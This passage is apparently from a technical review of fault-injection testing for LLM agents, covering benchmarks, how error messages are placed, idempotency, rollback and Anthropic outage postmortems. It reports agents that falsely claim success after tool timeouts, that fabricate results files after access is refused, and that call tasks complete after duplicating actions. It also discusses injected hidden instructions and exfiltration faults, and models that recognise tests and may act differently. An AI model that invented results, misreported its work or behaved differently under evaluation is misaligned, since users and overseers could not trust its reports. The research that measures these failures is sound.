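In one AgentCheck scenario, an agent running Llama 3.3 70B has to check a schedule for cron, a program that starts jobs at set times. In the clean run, the tool `validate_cron` marks the schedule as valid, and the agent reports that result.

In the faulted run, the same call times out. The agent has no result but tells the user that the schedule is valid and that it has created the job. This fails AgentCheck's test for a timeout, which requires the agent to admit the problem and not invent an answer.

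In the mitigated run, AgentCheck injects the same timeout with retries turned on. A layer of code around the tool catches the error and calls `validate_cron` again. The second call works, so the model receives the real result and answers correctly. AgentCheck then marks the fix as confirmed.

### Results on 12 types of fault

AgentCheck comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types:

- **Tool execution:** a timeout, a server error, a refusal of permission, or a renamed field.
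- **Data quality:** stale data, contradictory data, an answer to a different question, or an empty result without an error.
- **Security:** hidden instructions in a reply or in a tool's description, a false claim, or an instruction to send the user's data to an outside address.

Mazumder and Lia tested five agents. Two of them used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in different agent programs and got the same total. The table shows how many scenarios each agent passed:

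| Agent | Tool execution (of 40) | Data quality (of 40) | Security (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tool calls only | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning and acting | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Together the agents passed 92% of the tool-execution and security scenarios but only 48% of the data-quality scenarios. In one data-quality scenario, a user asks for India's current population, and AgentCheck replaces the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five agents presented the old number as current, even though the tool's reply included the year.

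These results agree with the earlier experiments on silent faults, but the exact pass rates are uncertain. The main score comes from fixed rules, while a language model separately classified how each agent responded. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed the rules in only 15 scenarios, yet the language model classified it as treating faulty data as correct in 55% of runs. Mazumder and Lia regard the 55% figure as an upper limit. They also wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves, and describe the findings as a hypothesis.

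AgentCheck does not remove all the noise either. In Mazumder and Lia's paper, two sets of results for Llama 3.3 70B without any protection differ. When tools answered the wrong question, for example, the model passed one scenario in ten in one set and three in ten in the other. A likely reason is that AgentCheck keeps the tools' replies the same between runs but not the model's. Mazumder and Lia got the same results when they reran 36 scenarios, and concluded that any difference between two runs comes from the fault. But given the differences between the two sets, a protection that changes a score by one or two scenarios may have had no effect.

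### Why a confirmed fix may fail elsewhere

Retries raised Llama's score on timeouts from three of the ten scenarios to all ten. However, AgentCheck breaks only one numbered call, so the next attempt is not affected. Every timeout in the test is therefore transient, and the same retries would not help if the airline's flight search stayed down.

The results for refused permission show this problem more clearly. With retries switched on, Llama passed all ten of those scenarios too. A real service would normally refuse the second request for the same reason, so the right response would be to tell the user.

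A fix can also stop working when engineers combine it with others. Retries alone fixed all ten timeouts, but retries combined with a format check and a filter for hidden instructions fixed only six. Mazumder and Lia do not explain the drop. AgentCheck confirms a fix if the agent now passes the checks it had failed. It does not require the agent to keep passing the others, so it could confirm a fix that damages another behaviour.

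Chawla and Koul measured how much a single recording leaves untested. They used six simulated incidents. In one, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 worth of shares and the agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. For each incident, they wrote a guard that blocks the harmful action. They then made 192 small changes to the guards' code, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to see whether their tests would detect the changes.

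Tests that replayed the incident but reran the guard caught 51 of the changes. Tests that replayed every step caught none, because the new code never ran. No test based on these recordings could have caught 110 of the changes, because the recorded request never reached the changed code or would have led to the same decision. None of the uncaught changes allowed the recorded action, but some might allow a slightly different one.

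To learn whether a fix works in general, the airline would have to vary which call fails, how long the fault lasts and what the customer wants. Replay makes each test easy to repeat, but every new path needs its own recording.

### Making the model repeat itself exactly

Woo and colleagues made the model deterministic instead. They ran it at temperature zero on their own inference engine (the program that runs a model), whose arithmetic does not depend on other users' requests. In their second study, they reran 666 conversations and got identical tokens in all of them, so they could attribute any difference in the model's next action to how they presented the error.

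The team used three kinds of error, each with a different correct response. After a temporary failure, the model should repeat the call. If the error names a wrong argument, the model should correct it. If permission is denied, the model should stop and tell the user.

They presented each error in five ways:

| Form | The failed call and its error | What the engine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Stay in the conversation | Nothing |
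| Guidance added | Stay in the conversation | A sentence of advice after the error |
| Exchange removed | Disappear | A note at the end of the user's earlier message |
| New user turn, exchange kept | Stay in the conversation | The same note in a new user message |
| New user turn, exchange removed | Disappear | The same note in a new user message |

The note repeats the call, its arguments and the error, and ends with the same advice as the second form. For a temporary failure, the advice includes "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." Because the advice states the right action, these tests measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose an error by itself.

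The position of the message about an error strongly affected whether models repeated the failed call. Qwen3-8B repeated it in none of 60 scenarios when a temporary error stayed in the tool's reply, in 8% when advice followed the error, and in all of them when the engine removed the failed exchange and put the note in the user's message. Four of the other five models in the first study repeated the call 12% to 37% of the time without the note and every time with it.

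### The Llama models that would not stop

Removing the failed exchange had a serious side effect on some Llama models. After a permission error in its original form, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases. With the exchange removed, it stopped in 2%, despite the note that retrying could not help. With the exchange kept and the note in a new user turn, it stopped in every case.

Woo and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly ever stopped even with the original error. Stronger wording made no difference, and with the instruction "Do not call any tool again" the model stopped in none of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 when a new user message followed the failed exchange, in 41 after two failures of its own, and in 58 after three. The model seems to have responded more to the conversation's structure than to its meaning, although the researchers do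 not claim to know the internal mechanism.

They compared all five forms on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and no form was best for every model. Keeping the exchange and adding a new user turn gave the correct action more often than removing the exchange, by 3.9 percentage points among seven mostly smaller models and 5.3 points among six larger ones. Almost all of this gain came from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Without those two models, the difference was close to zero in both groups, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the new turn.

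### From the next action to the whole task

A better next action does not always lead to a better result. Woo and colleagues therefore built the new-turn form into their engine and tested it on two public benchmarks. The engine now had to recognise errors from their text and choose the advice itself. These are the success rates on ToolMaze:

| Models | Fault | Advice off | Advice on |
|---|---|---|---|
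| Three with 7–8 billion parameters | None | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| | Transient | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| | Permanent | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| Two with 32–70 billion parameters | None | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| | Transient | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| | Permanent | 51.0% | 62.0% |

Across the two kinds of fault, the average gain was 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. The engine achieved this while giving the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. A program that knew the exact type of each injected fault did 17 to 19 points better than the engine, so accurate information about a fault can matter more than its placement.

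The same change had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, Kraishan's benchmark that compares announced errors with silent faults. Scores on announced errors changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about two points. Loud/Quiet scores the state of the records at the end of a long task, so one better decision may not affect the result. The engine also gives no advice when a tool is missing, which is one of the benchmark's three announced faults. Some runs may not have contained a fault, since in Kraishan's own experiments missing tools took effect in only 71% of the runs that should have had them, and renamed parameters in only 74%.

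A deterministic engine, which always picks the most probable token, also hides how close a decision was. A model with a 51% chance of retrying and one with a 99% chance could both appear to retry every time, and a small change in wording could make the first never retry. Woo and colleagues did not test ordinary random sampling, so these effects may differ in size in a deployed agent. Repeating an identical run adds no evidence, so the researchers can learn more only by testing new tasks. An airline that rents its model could usually apply this method only to a separate open-weight model.

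### An injector's wording is part of the fault

If moving an error message can cut a model's rate of successful stopping from 95% to 2%, "the flight search times out" is an incomplete description of a fault. Two experiments could simulate the same timeout and lead to opposite conclusions about the same model because one puts the error in the tool's reply and the other puts it in a user message. The experimenter has to report the error's exact text, where it appears and what else remains in the conversation.

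The way an error is presented can also affect whether an agent is honest. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six small tasks that needed data from a service, and made the service refuse access. With the original error, the agent wrote a results file anyway in two of six runs with Qwen3-8B and three of six with Qwen3-32B. It had no data, so it must have made up the contents. With the note in a new user turn, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an airline might prevent some false confirmations by changing how its program passes on errors.

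The software that runs the model can affect results as much as the fault does. On ToolMaze tasks without any fault, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 82% of runs on the team's engine and 24% on llama.cpp, a widely used alternative. A control group therefore has to use the same serving software and message format as the group with the fault.

Test tools can also contain unintended faults. The sandbox in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) silently ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that misspelled one when filtering a database received every record. The researchers had to invalidate six pilot runs and discard another 45. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a simulated search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub did not support common search terms, but agents kept using them as they would on the real site.

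The airline can reduce these problems by copying error messages from its own logs and sending them through the code that handles real errors. It should then save the whole prompt the model received, as well as the injector's record of what it did. If the wording of the real messages varies, the experiment should include several versions.

### Can agents tell that a fault is a test?

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently from one that believes it is serving a real customer. Fortune reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios because the model had so often recognised them as tests.

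*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to tell tests from real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each company's family did best. But a model that can make this distinction when asked may not do so unprompted during a task.

Simulated tool replies seem to be one of the clues that a session is not real. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, took the opening requests from 50 real coding sessions and had a language model simulate the rest, including the tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 then compared each simulation with the real session and judged the simulation more realistic less than 20% of the time, even with the better of two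 methods for adding realism. The task was the same in both, so something else must have made the simulation less convincing. Replies recorded from real tools should be harder to recognise.

Odd details can have the same effect. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents in early trials inferred that they were in a simulation, partly because the sensors' timestamps counted up from zero. After the researchers corrected these details, words like "simulation" appeared in only three reports across 672 runs. *Trilemma* (2026) has a category for agents that blame a strange message or timestamp on whoever built the scenario. An injected reply with an unlikely date could raise the same suspicion.

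Other evidence suggests that agents rarely mention suspecting a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), researchers planted hints about preferences in tool results. On average, the models' reasoning treated the task as a test in 0.9% of those cases, and the rate was below 5% for each of the 15 models. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic reports of Mythos 5.

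It is also hard to predict how recognizing the test would change an agent's behaviour. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* found that Gemini behaved more ethically when it thought a scenario was a trap or a safety test, and less ethically when it thought it was a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. The comparison does not show that these beliefs caused the behaviour. An airline agent that suspected a test might check a booking more carefully than usual, or skip the check because it thought the customer was imaginary.

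None of these studies measured whether agents recognise injected tool faults as tests. They used audits of harmful behaviour, questions about transcripts, or planted hints, so their rates cannot be applied to a timeout or a wrong flight list. Engineers could study this by replaying an error from a real outage and an artificial version of it in otherwise identical runs, then comparing what the agent does and how often it mentions a test in its reasoning. Experiments on live traffic have an advantage because the customer, the records and every other reply are real, but a badly worded error could still look artificial.

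## Experiments on lost replies, repeated actions and limits on damage

An agent updates a customer's support ticket, but the reply gets lost. If the agent sends the update again, it may make the change twice. If it assumes the update worked, the customer may wait for a change that never happened. If it stops, nobody knows whether the ticket changed. A lost reply is the reverse of a false success message, where a tool reports a change it never made.

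Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested three protections that ordinary software uses against this problem:

- **Idempotency** means that a repeated request has only one effect. The sender attaches a unique key to the request, and the service keeps a list of the keys it has processed. If the same key arrives again, the service does not repeat the action.
- **An action ledger** is the agent program's own record of its actions. The program makes an entry before it sends a request and marks the entry as complete afterwards, so after a crash it can find the actions it left unfinished.
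- **Reconciliation** means checking the target system after a crash or a lost reply to find out whether the action took effect.

Some actions are idempotent without a key. Assigning a passenger to seat 14C twice leaves the passenger in 14C, but paying a €100 refund twice costs the airline €200.

### What each protection adds

Xu recorded 96 responses from two models to 24 invented cases. The responses asked for one of three actions: adding an alert, updating a ticket or moving a case to a new status. Xu then gave the same responses to several versions of an agent program and injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes, repeated requests and failed writes to disk. A separate log in the target system recorded what really happened. There were 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, with the same counts on both for these outcomes:

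| Version of the program | Repeated effects after a crash or repeated request | Outcome unknown after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| All three protections | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| No reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Each of three simpler programs | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |

Without reconciliation, the program made no duplicates but could not determine whether any of the 100 interrupted actions had worked. Removing the ledger and some related features also caused no duplicates, but it reduced successful recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. The target's own check for repeated keys therefore probably prevented the duplicates, while the ledger and reconciliation helped the program finish the task.

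A follow-up test with lost and delayed replies shows why the simpler programs did not always repeat an effect. They repeated every alert and ticket update but never a change of case status, because the target first checked that the case still had its old status. Xu counts every repeated write, although saving the same ticket twice may be harmless.

The full program handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. On Windows it added about 0.09 seconds to a typical action, which a customer would hardly notice, but 1.3 seconds at the 95th percentile. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

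No model ran during the trials. Every version of the program received the same requests, which makes the comparison clean, but the trials don't show how a live agent would respond to a lost reply. The agent might look up the ticket, reword the update, try another tool or tell the customer that nothing went wrong. The 7,513 trials also reused just 24 cases, so they provide far less independent evidence than 7,513 different cases would.

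### When a live model has to decide

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine live models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A log recorded every effect, so a duplicate counted even if the agent later reversed it.

After an ordinary lost reply, the six strongest models usually looked up the record, saw that the request had worked and did not repeat it. They made a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs. But when the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they made a duplicate in 56% of runs, because they checked too early, found nothing and tried again. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%, because the agent received a normal success message and had no reason to check.

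Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late requests. In the proof, an agent retries within time *T* if it finds no sign of the action, and a change takes up to time *λ* to appear in the records. If the original request takes effect more than *T* + *λ* after the timeout, the agent sees the same thing it would have seen if the request had failed. An agent that always completes the task after a real failure will therefore retry in this case too, and create a duplicate.

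Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score each decision across all the situations that look the same to the agent, so a lucky retry does not count as a justified one. For the airline, the number of refunds a customer receives would be:

| What the agent does after the timeout | The request failed | It is still on its way | It has already worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it again with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
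| Sends it again without a key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Checks the records, then sends it again if it finds nothing | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumes that it worked | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third row assumes that the records are up to date. Only reusing the same key gives the right result every time. Li shows that it is enough to resend a request with its original key until a reply arrives, if the service returns the original result. This qualifies Xu's title, because idempotency can also provide recovery when the service stores results. Xu's program didn't resend an unfinished action, but reported it as unknown.

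Waiting before the check works if the delay has a short, known limit. With a delay of 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour raised the share of runs with exactly one effect to only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. Across all the faults, adding keys to every action that needed one reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%.

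Keys prevent duplicates only if the service checks them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 tasks in which the reply to a successful action was lost. Simple retries created duplicates in 53% of trials. Retries with keys created none in the three services that checked the keys, but the other nine services did not check them, so the overall rate was still 45%.

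The agent also has to use the right key. In Li's experiment, agents repeated 432 late requests with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. Liu and colleagues found that when the prompt contained only a valid key, GPT-5.6 Luna reused it in all 40 decisions. When they added an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key", the model reused the valid one in only 10 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models made no such mistakes. An airline can avoid this risk by having its program, rather than the model, attach the keys.

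To find duplicates, an injector that simulates timeouts has to let some requests through and drop or delay the reply, and let others take effect late. If it blocks requests before they reach the service, retries are harmless and the agent looks safe. Engineers also have to count effects in the service's own records, since agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs where they had created a duplicate.

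### When every call succeeds and the task still fails

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but they total €1,600. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer loses €900.

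Their analysis uses an effect history, a record that separates what happened in the world from what the agent's program observed. In this notation, a payment either happened or didn't, and "unknown" describes only the program's information. They define eight patterns that a safe system should exclude:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice twice |
| Missing effect | The agent completes an order although the payment failed |
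| Compensation without knowing the outcome | The agent refunds a payment that may never have happened |
| Leftover effect | A non-refundable flight remains after the trip falls through |
| Effect that comes too early | A job offer goes out before a manager rejects the candidate |
| Dependence on a cancelled effect | Invitations name a room that the agent later gives up |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible changes to one file |
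| Outside reaction to a cancelled effect | A supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it |

The first three patterns correspond to the three risky things a program can do when it does not know an action's outcome: repeat the action, carry on, or reverse the action. The list comes from reasoning, not from observed failures, so it does not show how common each pattern is. Trofimov and Novikov conjecture that their categories cover every loss of control their notation can express, but leave the formal proofs to future work.

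The list is still useful for designing a chaos experiment. Engineers would miss the failed trip if they based the steady state on successful calls or logged only the tools' replies. For the airline, they would have to compare what the customer asked for with all the payments, bookings and messages that remain at the end of the conversation.

Tools rarely provide the information an agent needs to avoid these patterns. Trofimov and Novikov collected descriptions of 98,291 tools from public MCP servers. MCP has a standard label for tools that are safe to call twice, but none for an idempotency key, a way to check an outcome or a way to undo an action. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools, and 47% of the others had no standard labels. The researchers did not call any of the tools, so some may have better protections than their labels indicate.

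### Why a 1% share does not limit the damage

Restricting an experiment to 1% of traffic limits how many tasks are exposed to a fault, but not how much harm each task can do. If the airline's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day, ten of them are exposed. If the agent is allowed to refund up to €5,000 per request, those ten could cost €50,000 even if no refund is paid twice. An agent that can cancel any reservation could also harm customers who are not in the experiment.

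The closest precedent comes from payment systems built on ordinary software, since lost bookmarks at Netflix carry no such risk. InfoQ's *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems*, a 2026 account by an engineer, describes a nightly job that settled about 50,000 transactions in 75 seconds. The job ran on cheap cloud capacity that the provider could take back at short notice. When the team simulated losing that capacity after 58 seconds, 14,000 transactions were left half done. The company's database listed their settlement as started, but the clearing house had no record of them.

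The automatic recovery code expected each transaction to be either settled or untouched. It could not handle transactions that were neither, so staff needed six hours to repair the records by hand. The team then moved the job to capacity that the provider would not take back. The experiment involved only a tiny share of the company's running programs, which is why InfoQ warns that "ten percent of tasks" can misstate the blast radius of a payment experiment.

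InfoQ recommends choosing targets by the risk of their transactions. A team would start with programs that write audit logs, move on to backup payment services at quiet hours, and test the main payment service last, which usually takes six to twelve months. Each experiment needs a written stop condition, such as a limit on the age of the oldest unresolved transaction. The account covers one team's experience and has no comparison group, but its advice suits agents well because their tools also differ greatly in the harm they can do.

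*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests several layers of limits on agents, including a sandbox around the program and restrictions on network access, the rate of calls and total spending. Each layer also removes some of the agent's abilities, so a tightly limited agent may behave differently from the one that serves customers.

### What remains after the injector stops

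Switching off the injector prevents new faults but does not undo what the agent has already done. Transactions in progress continue after the experiment ends, according to InfoQ. An agent can also keep a false value in its memory and act on it days later.

*Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) tested this by altering an agent's notes during research tasks. When the researchers changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false plan. When they changed a fact a few steps after the agent had established it, the agent often noticed, because the original search results were still in its context. If the agent had cleared its context in the meantime, it never recovered, because it no longer had the evidence to check the note against. The researchers report no exact rates.

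Deleting the false note may not be enough. In *StateWise* (2026), removing one corrupted record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task. An agent may also have copied the mistake elsewhere. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case where the wrong name for a button appeared in the stored evidence, an observation based on it and a summary. Methods that only deleted the false memories did not recover the right answer, but the successful repair also repeated the steps that had depended on them.

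Undoing changes outside the agent is harder still. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring the original state exactly. Someone must have saved that state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A refund tool that can reverse a payment does not meet the last condition if the customer has already spent the money.

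Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 MCP tools. They placed 203 outside the safest class, including 115 in the class whose actions are hardest to undo. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI assistant's help, the new ratings matched the draft for 75 and were more severe for 67. In tests with files, Waghmare and Sufi also found that restoring a saved copy could erase a colleague's later work.

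Restoring only the agent's memory can make matters worse. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), agents saved a wrong value in a system, and the researchers rewrote the agents' histories to show the right one but left the system unchanged. This hurt the agents' later work, even though the correct value was now in their context. If the airline did the same after a mistaken refund, its agent would have no reason to look for the mistake.

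An agent that returns to an earlier point may repeat a payment. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to the moment before a bank transfer. It sent the money again in all ten trials, each time with a new reference number, so the bank's check for duplicates did not catch it. In ten runs without a restore, the agent never repeated the transfer. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) restore the agent's context and files together. This improved its results on long engineering tasks, but they note that it cannot undo calls to outside services. Any rollback therefore has to leave the record of real payments intact.

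Few systems offer even a partial rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### A refund test with a known worst case

Suppose the airline has cancelled several flights and owes each passenger €100. It wants to know what its agent does when a refund goes through but the reply gets lost. The hypothesis is that no customer receives two refunds or a false message about a refund. The airline exposes 50 customers to the fault and assigns another 50 to a control group with the same limits and a separate account.

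Five limits apply to each group:

- **Shadow records.** The agent reads and edits copies of the bookings. Staff transfer correct changes to the real records after each conversation.
- **Spending cap.** A payment program that the model cannot change allows at most €200 per conversation. This leaves room for one duplicate, because a cap of €100 would block the very mistake that the airline wants to observe.
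- **Reversible actions.** Refunds stay pending for 24 hours, during which the airline can cancel them. The agent can read bookings, issue refunds and transfer customers to a human, but it cannot cancel or change flights.
- **Memory rollback.** The program saves the agent's memory before each conversation and restores it afterwards. The payment log is separate and never rolls back.
- **Stop rule.** At most five conversations per group may be open or unchecked at a time. A conversation counts as checked once the payment provider has given a final status for every request and staff have compared the amounts and messages with its records. The test stops at the first wrong payment or false message, or if any payment has no final status after ten minutes. The payment program then blocks new refunds, and staff take over the open conversations.

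If *m* is the maximum number of unchecked conversations and *c* is the cap on each, the most the airline can lose in the fault group is:

*L* = *m* × *c* = 5 × €200 = €1,000

This assumes that every payment in those five conversations is wrong and that the airline cancels none of them. If the payment program can only send money back to the customer's original card, the airline owed the first €100 in each conversation anyway, so the loss is at most €500.

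The calculation also depends on the checks catching mistakes. If they missed every one, 50 conversations could cost €10,000. The airline can limit payouts, even if the checks fail completely, by putting only €5,500 into the account for the fault group, enough for 45 correct refunds and five double ones.

A spending cap does not limit what customers lose by acting on a false message. For example, a customer who believes a refund has arrived might overdraw a bank account. If the checks work, they limit the number of such customers to five, and small refunds make serious consequences less likely, but the airline cannot calculate a maximum for these losses.

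Each limit also makes the test less realistic:

| Limit | What the test can no longer show |
|---|---|
| Shadow records | Conflicts with staff or other agents who change the same booking during the conversation |
| Spending cap | Mistakes with large refunds, and what the agent would do after a second duplicate |
| Reversible actions | Whether the agent would respond to the lost reply by cancelling or changing a flight |
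| Memory rollback | Whether a false note would affect the next customer |
| Stop rule | How often mistakes happen, since the first one ends the test, and any harm that appears weeks later |

The test is also small, so even if none of the 50 conversations with the fault led to a double refund, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Running 500 conversations would lower this limit to about 0.6%. The loss would still be at most €1,000 if the checks worked, but the account would need to hold about €50,500, so far more could be lost if the monitoring failed.

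The airline can study some of the missing conditions in a full simulation, where the agent keeps its memory between conversations and can use every tool without touching real money. InfoQ's team similarly ran a copy of its payment system on artificial traffic, but found that real traffic varies in ways the copy did not reproduce. After the simulation, the airline could relax the live test's limits one at a time, recalculating the worst case before each step. For example, it could let the agent change flights that still have plenty of empty seats.

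## What incidents and engineering practice show about deployed agents

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the decline to three bugs in the systems that run its models in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). For an agent built on Claude, these would mostly have been silent faults in its model service, which kept returning replies while their quality dropped.

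### Three bugs behind one model name

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Customers can reach the models through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

From 5 August, the first bug wrongly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a million-token context. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests over its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

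The second bug, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear. An English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.

The third bug affected how the servers find the most probable next tokens. A fault in the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) sometimes made the fast, approximate method they used return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and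 thinks it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company has since switched to an exact method.

Batch size depends on how busy a service is, so other customers' traffic could have helped to switch this fault on and off. Setting the temperature to zero would not have been a reliable protection, because the bug behind the 2024 workaround sometimes discarded the most probable token at that setting.

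Anthropic does not report what share of requests the second and third bugs affected, and it does not measure how much worse any of the three bugs made the answers. The postmortem therefore shows how far a silent fault can spread, but not how many tasks failed because of it.

### Why some users met the fault repeatedly

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests probably went there too. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

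In the airline's booking change, which takes six model calls, sticky routing would concentrate the misrouted calls in fewer conversations. If each call separately had a 16% chance of going to the wrong server, about 65% of conversations would include a misrouted call, but most of those would have only one or two. With perfectly sticky routing, only 16% of conversations would be affected, but all six of their calls would go to the wrong server. The average number of misrouted calls is the same in both cases, but sticky routing is more dangerous for the customers affected because the agent never gets a good reply that might help it recover.

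Netflix's experiments are sticky on purpose, but Netflix knows who is in the group and can stop the experiment.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations and releases them to small canary groups first, but these steps did not reveal the decline that users reported. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged reply does not always change the result of a task. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

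A bug that affects so few requests is hard to detect from the overall success rate. Even if every misrouted request had failed, they made up only 0.8% of requests, so the rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. That is well within the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on its production systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code directly. His criticism is fair for the third bug, since a test could compare the approximate method with the exact one without prompting a model. However, such a test would have to cover the right batch sizes, and it would not have caught the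 routing error.

Failures that return errors are much easier to notice than silent ones. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to return errors. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), the problem began at 17:23 UTC, and the company posted its first notice six minutes later. The routing bug, by contrast, lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix.

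### The Claude Code changes of 2026

In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse. This time the cause lay in the software around the model, as the company explains in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Three separate changes were responsible:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
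| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the removal on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had acted |
| New length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off, and Anthropic told users about it. The second was meant to happen once per session. Because of the bug, the agent kept working but lost the reasoning behind its earlier edits and tool calls, and users noticed repetition and odd tool choices. The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

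The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard for engineers to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

Customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. But a company that built its agent on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's developer kit, could have been running a different agent in April from the one it tested in February, even with the same model.

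### What hidden state does to an experiment

A model provider's routing, chips, software and experiments can affect an agent's next action, but a tester who rents the model cannot observe or reset them.

Suppose that misrouting lowers the airline agent's success rate from 80% to 60% in the affected conversations. Anthropic published no such figure, so this drop is invented. The overall success rate would be 79.8% with 0.8% of conversations affected and 76.8% with 16% affected. If the airline had measured its steady state in early August and injected a harmless fault during the worst hour, it would have seen a three-point drop and blamed the fault. A randomly assigned control group in the same hour would have shown the same drop.

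Even two groups that run at the same time may be served differently. The airline should not, for example, send one group through Bedrock and the other through Anthropic's own interface, because the first bug was far more common on the latter. Separate accounts for the two groups could cause a similar problem if routing sticks to accounts. If 16% of accounts were stuck on bad servers, the chance that exactly one of the two groups was affected would be:

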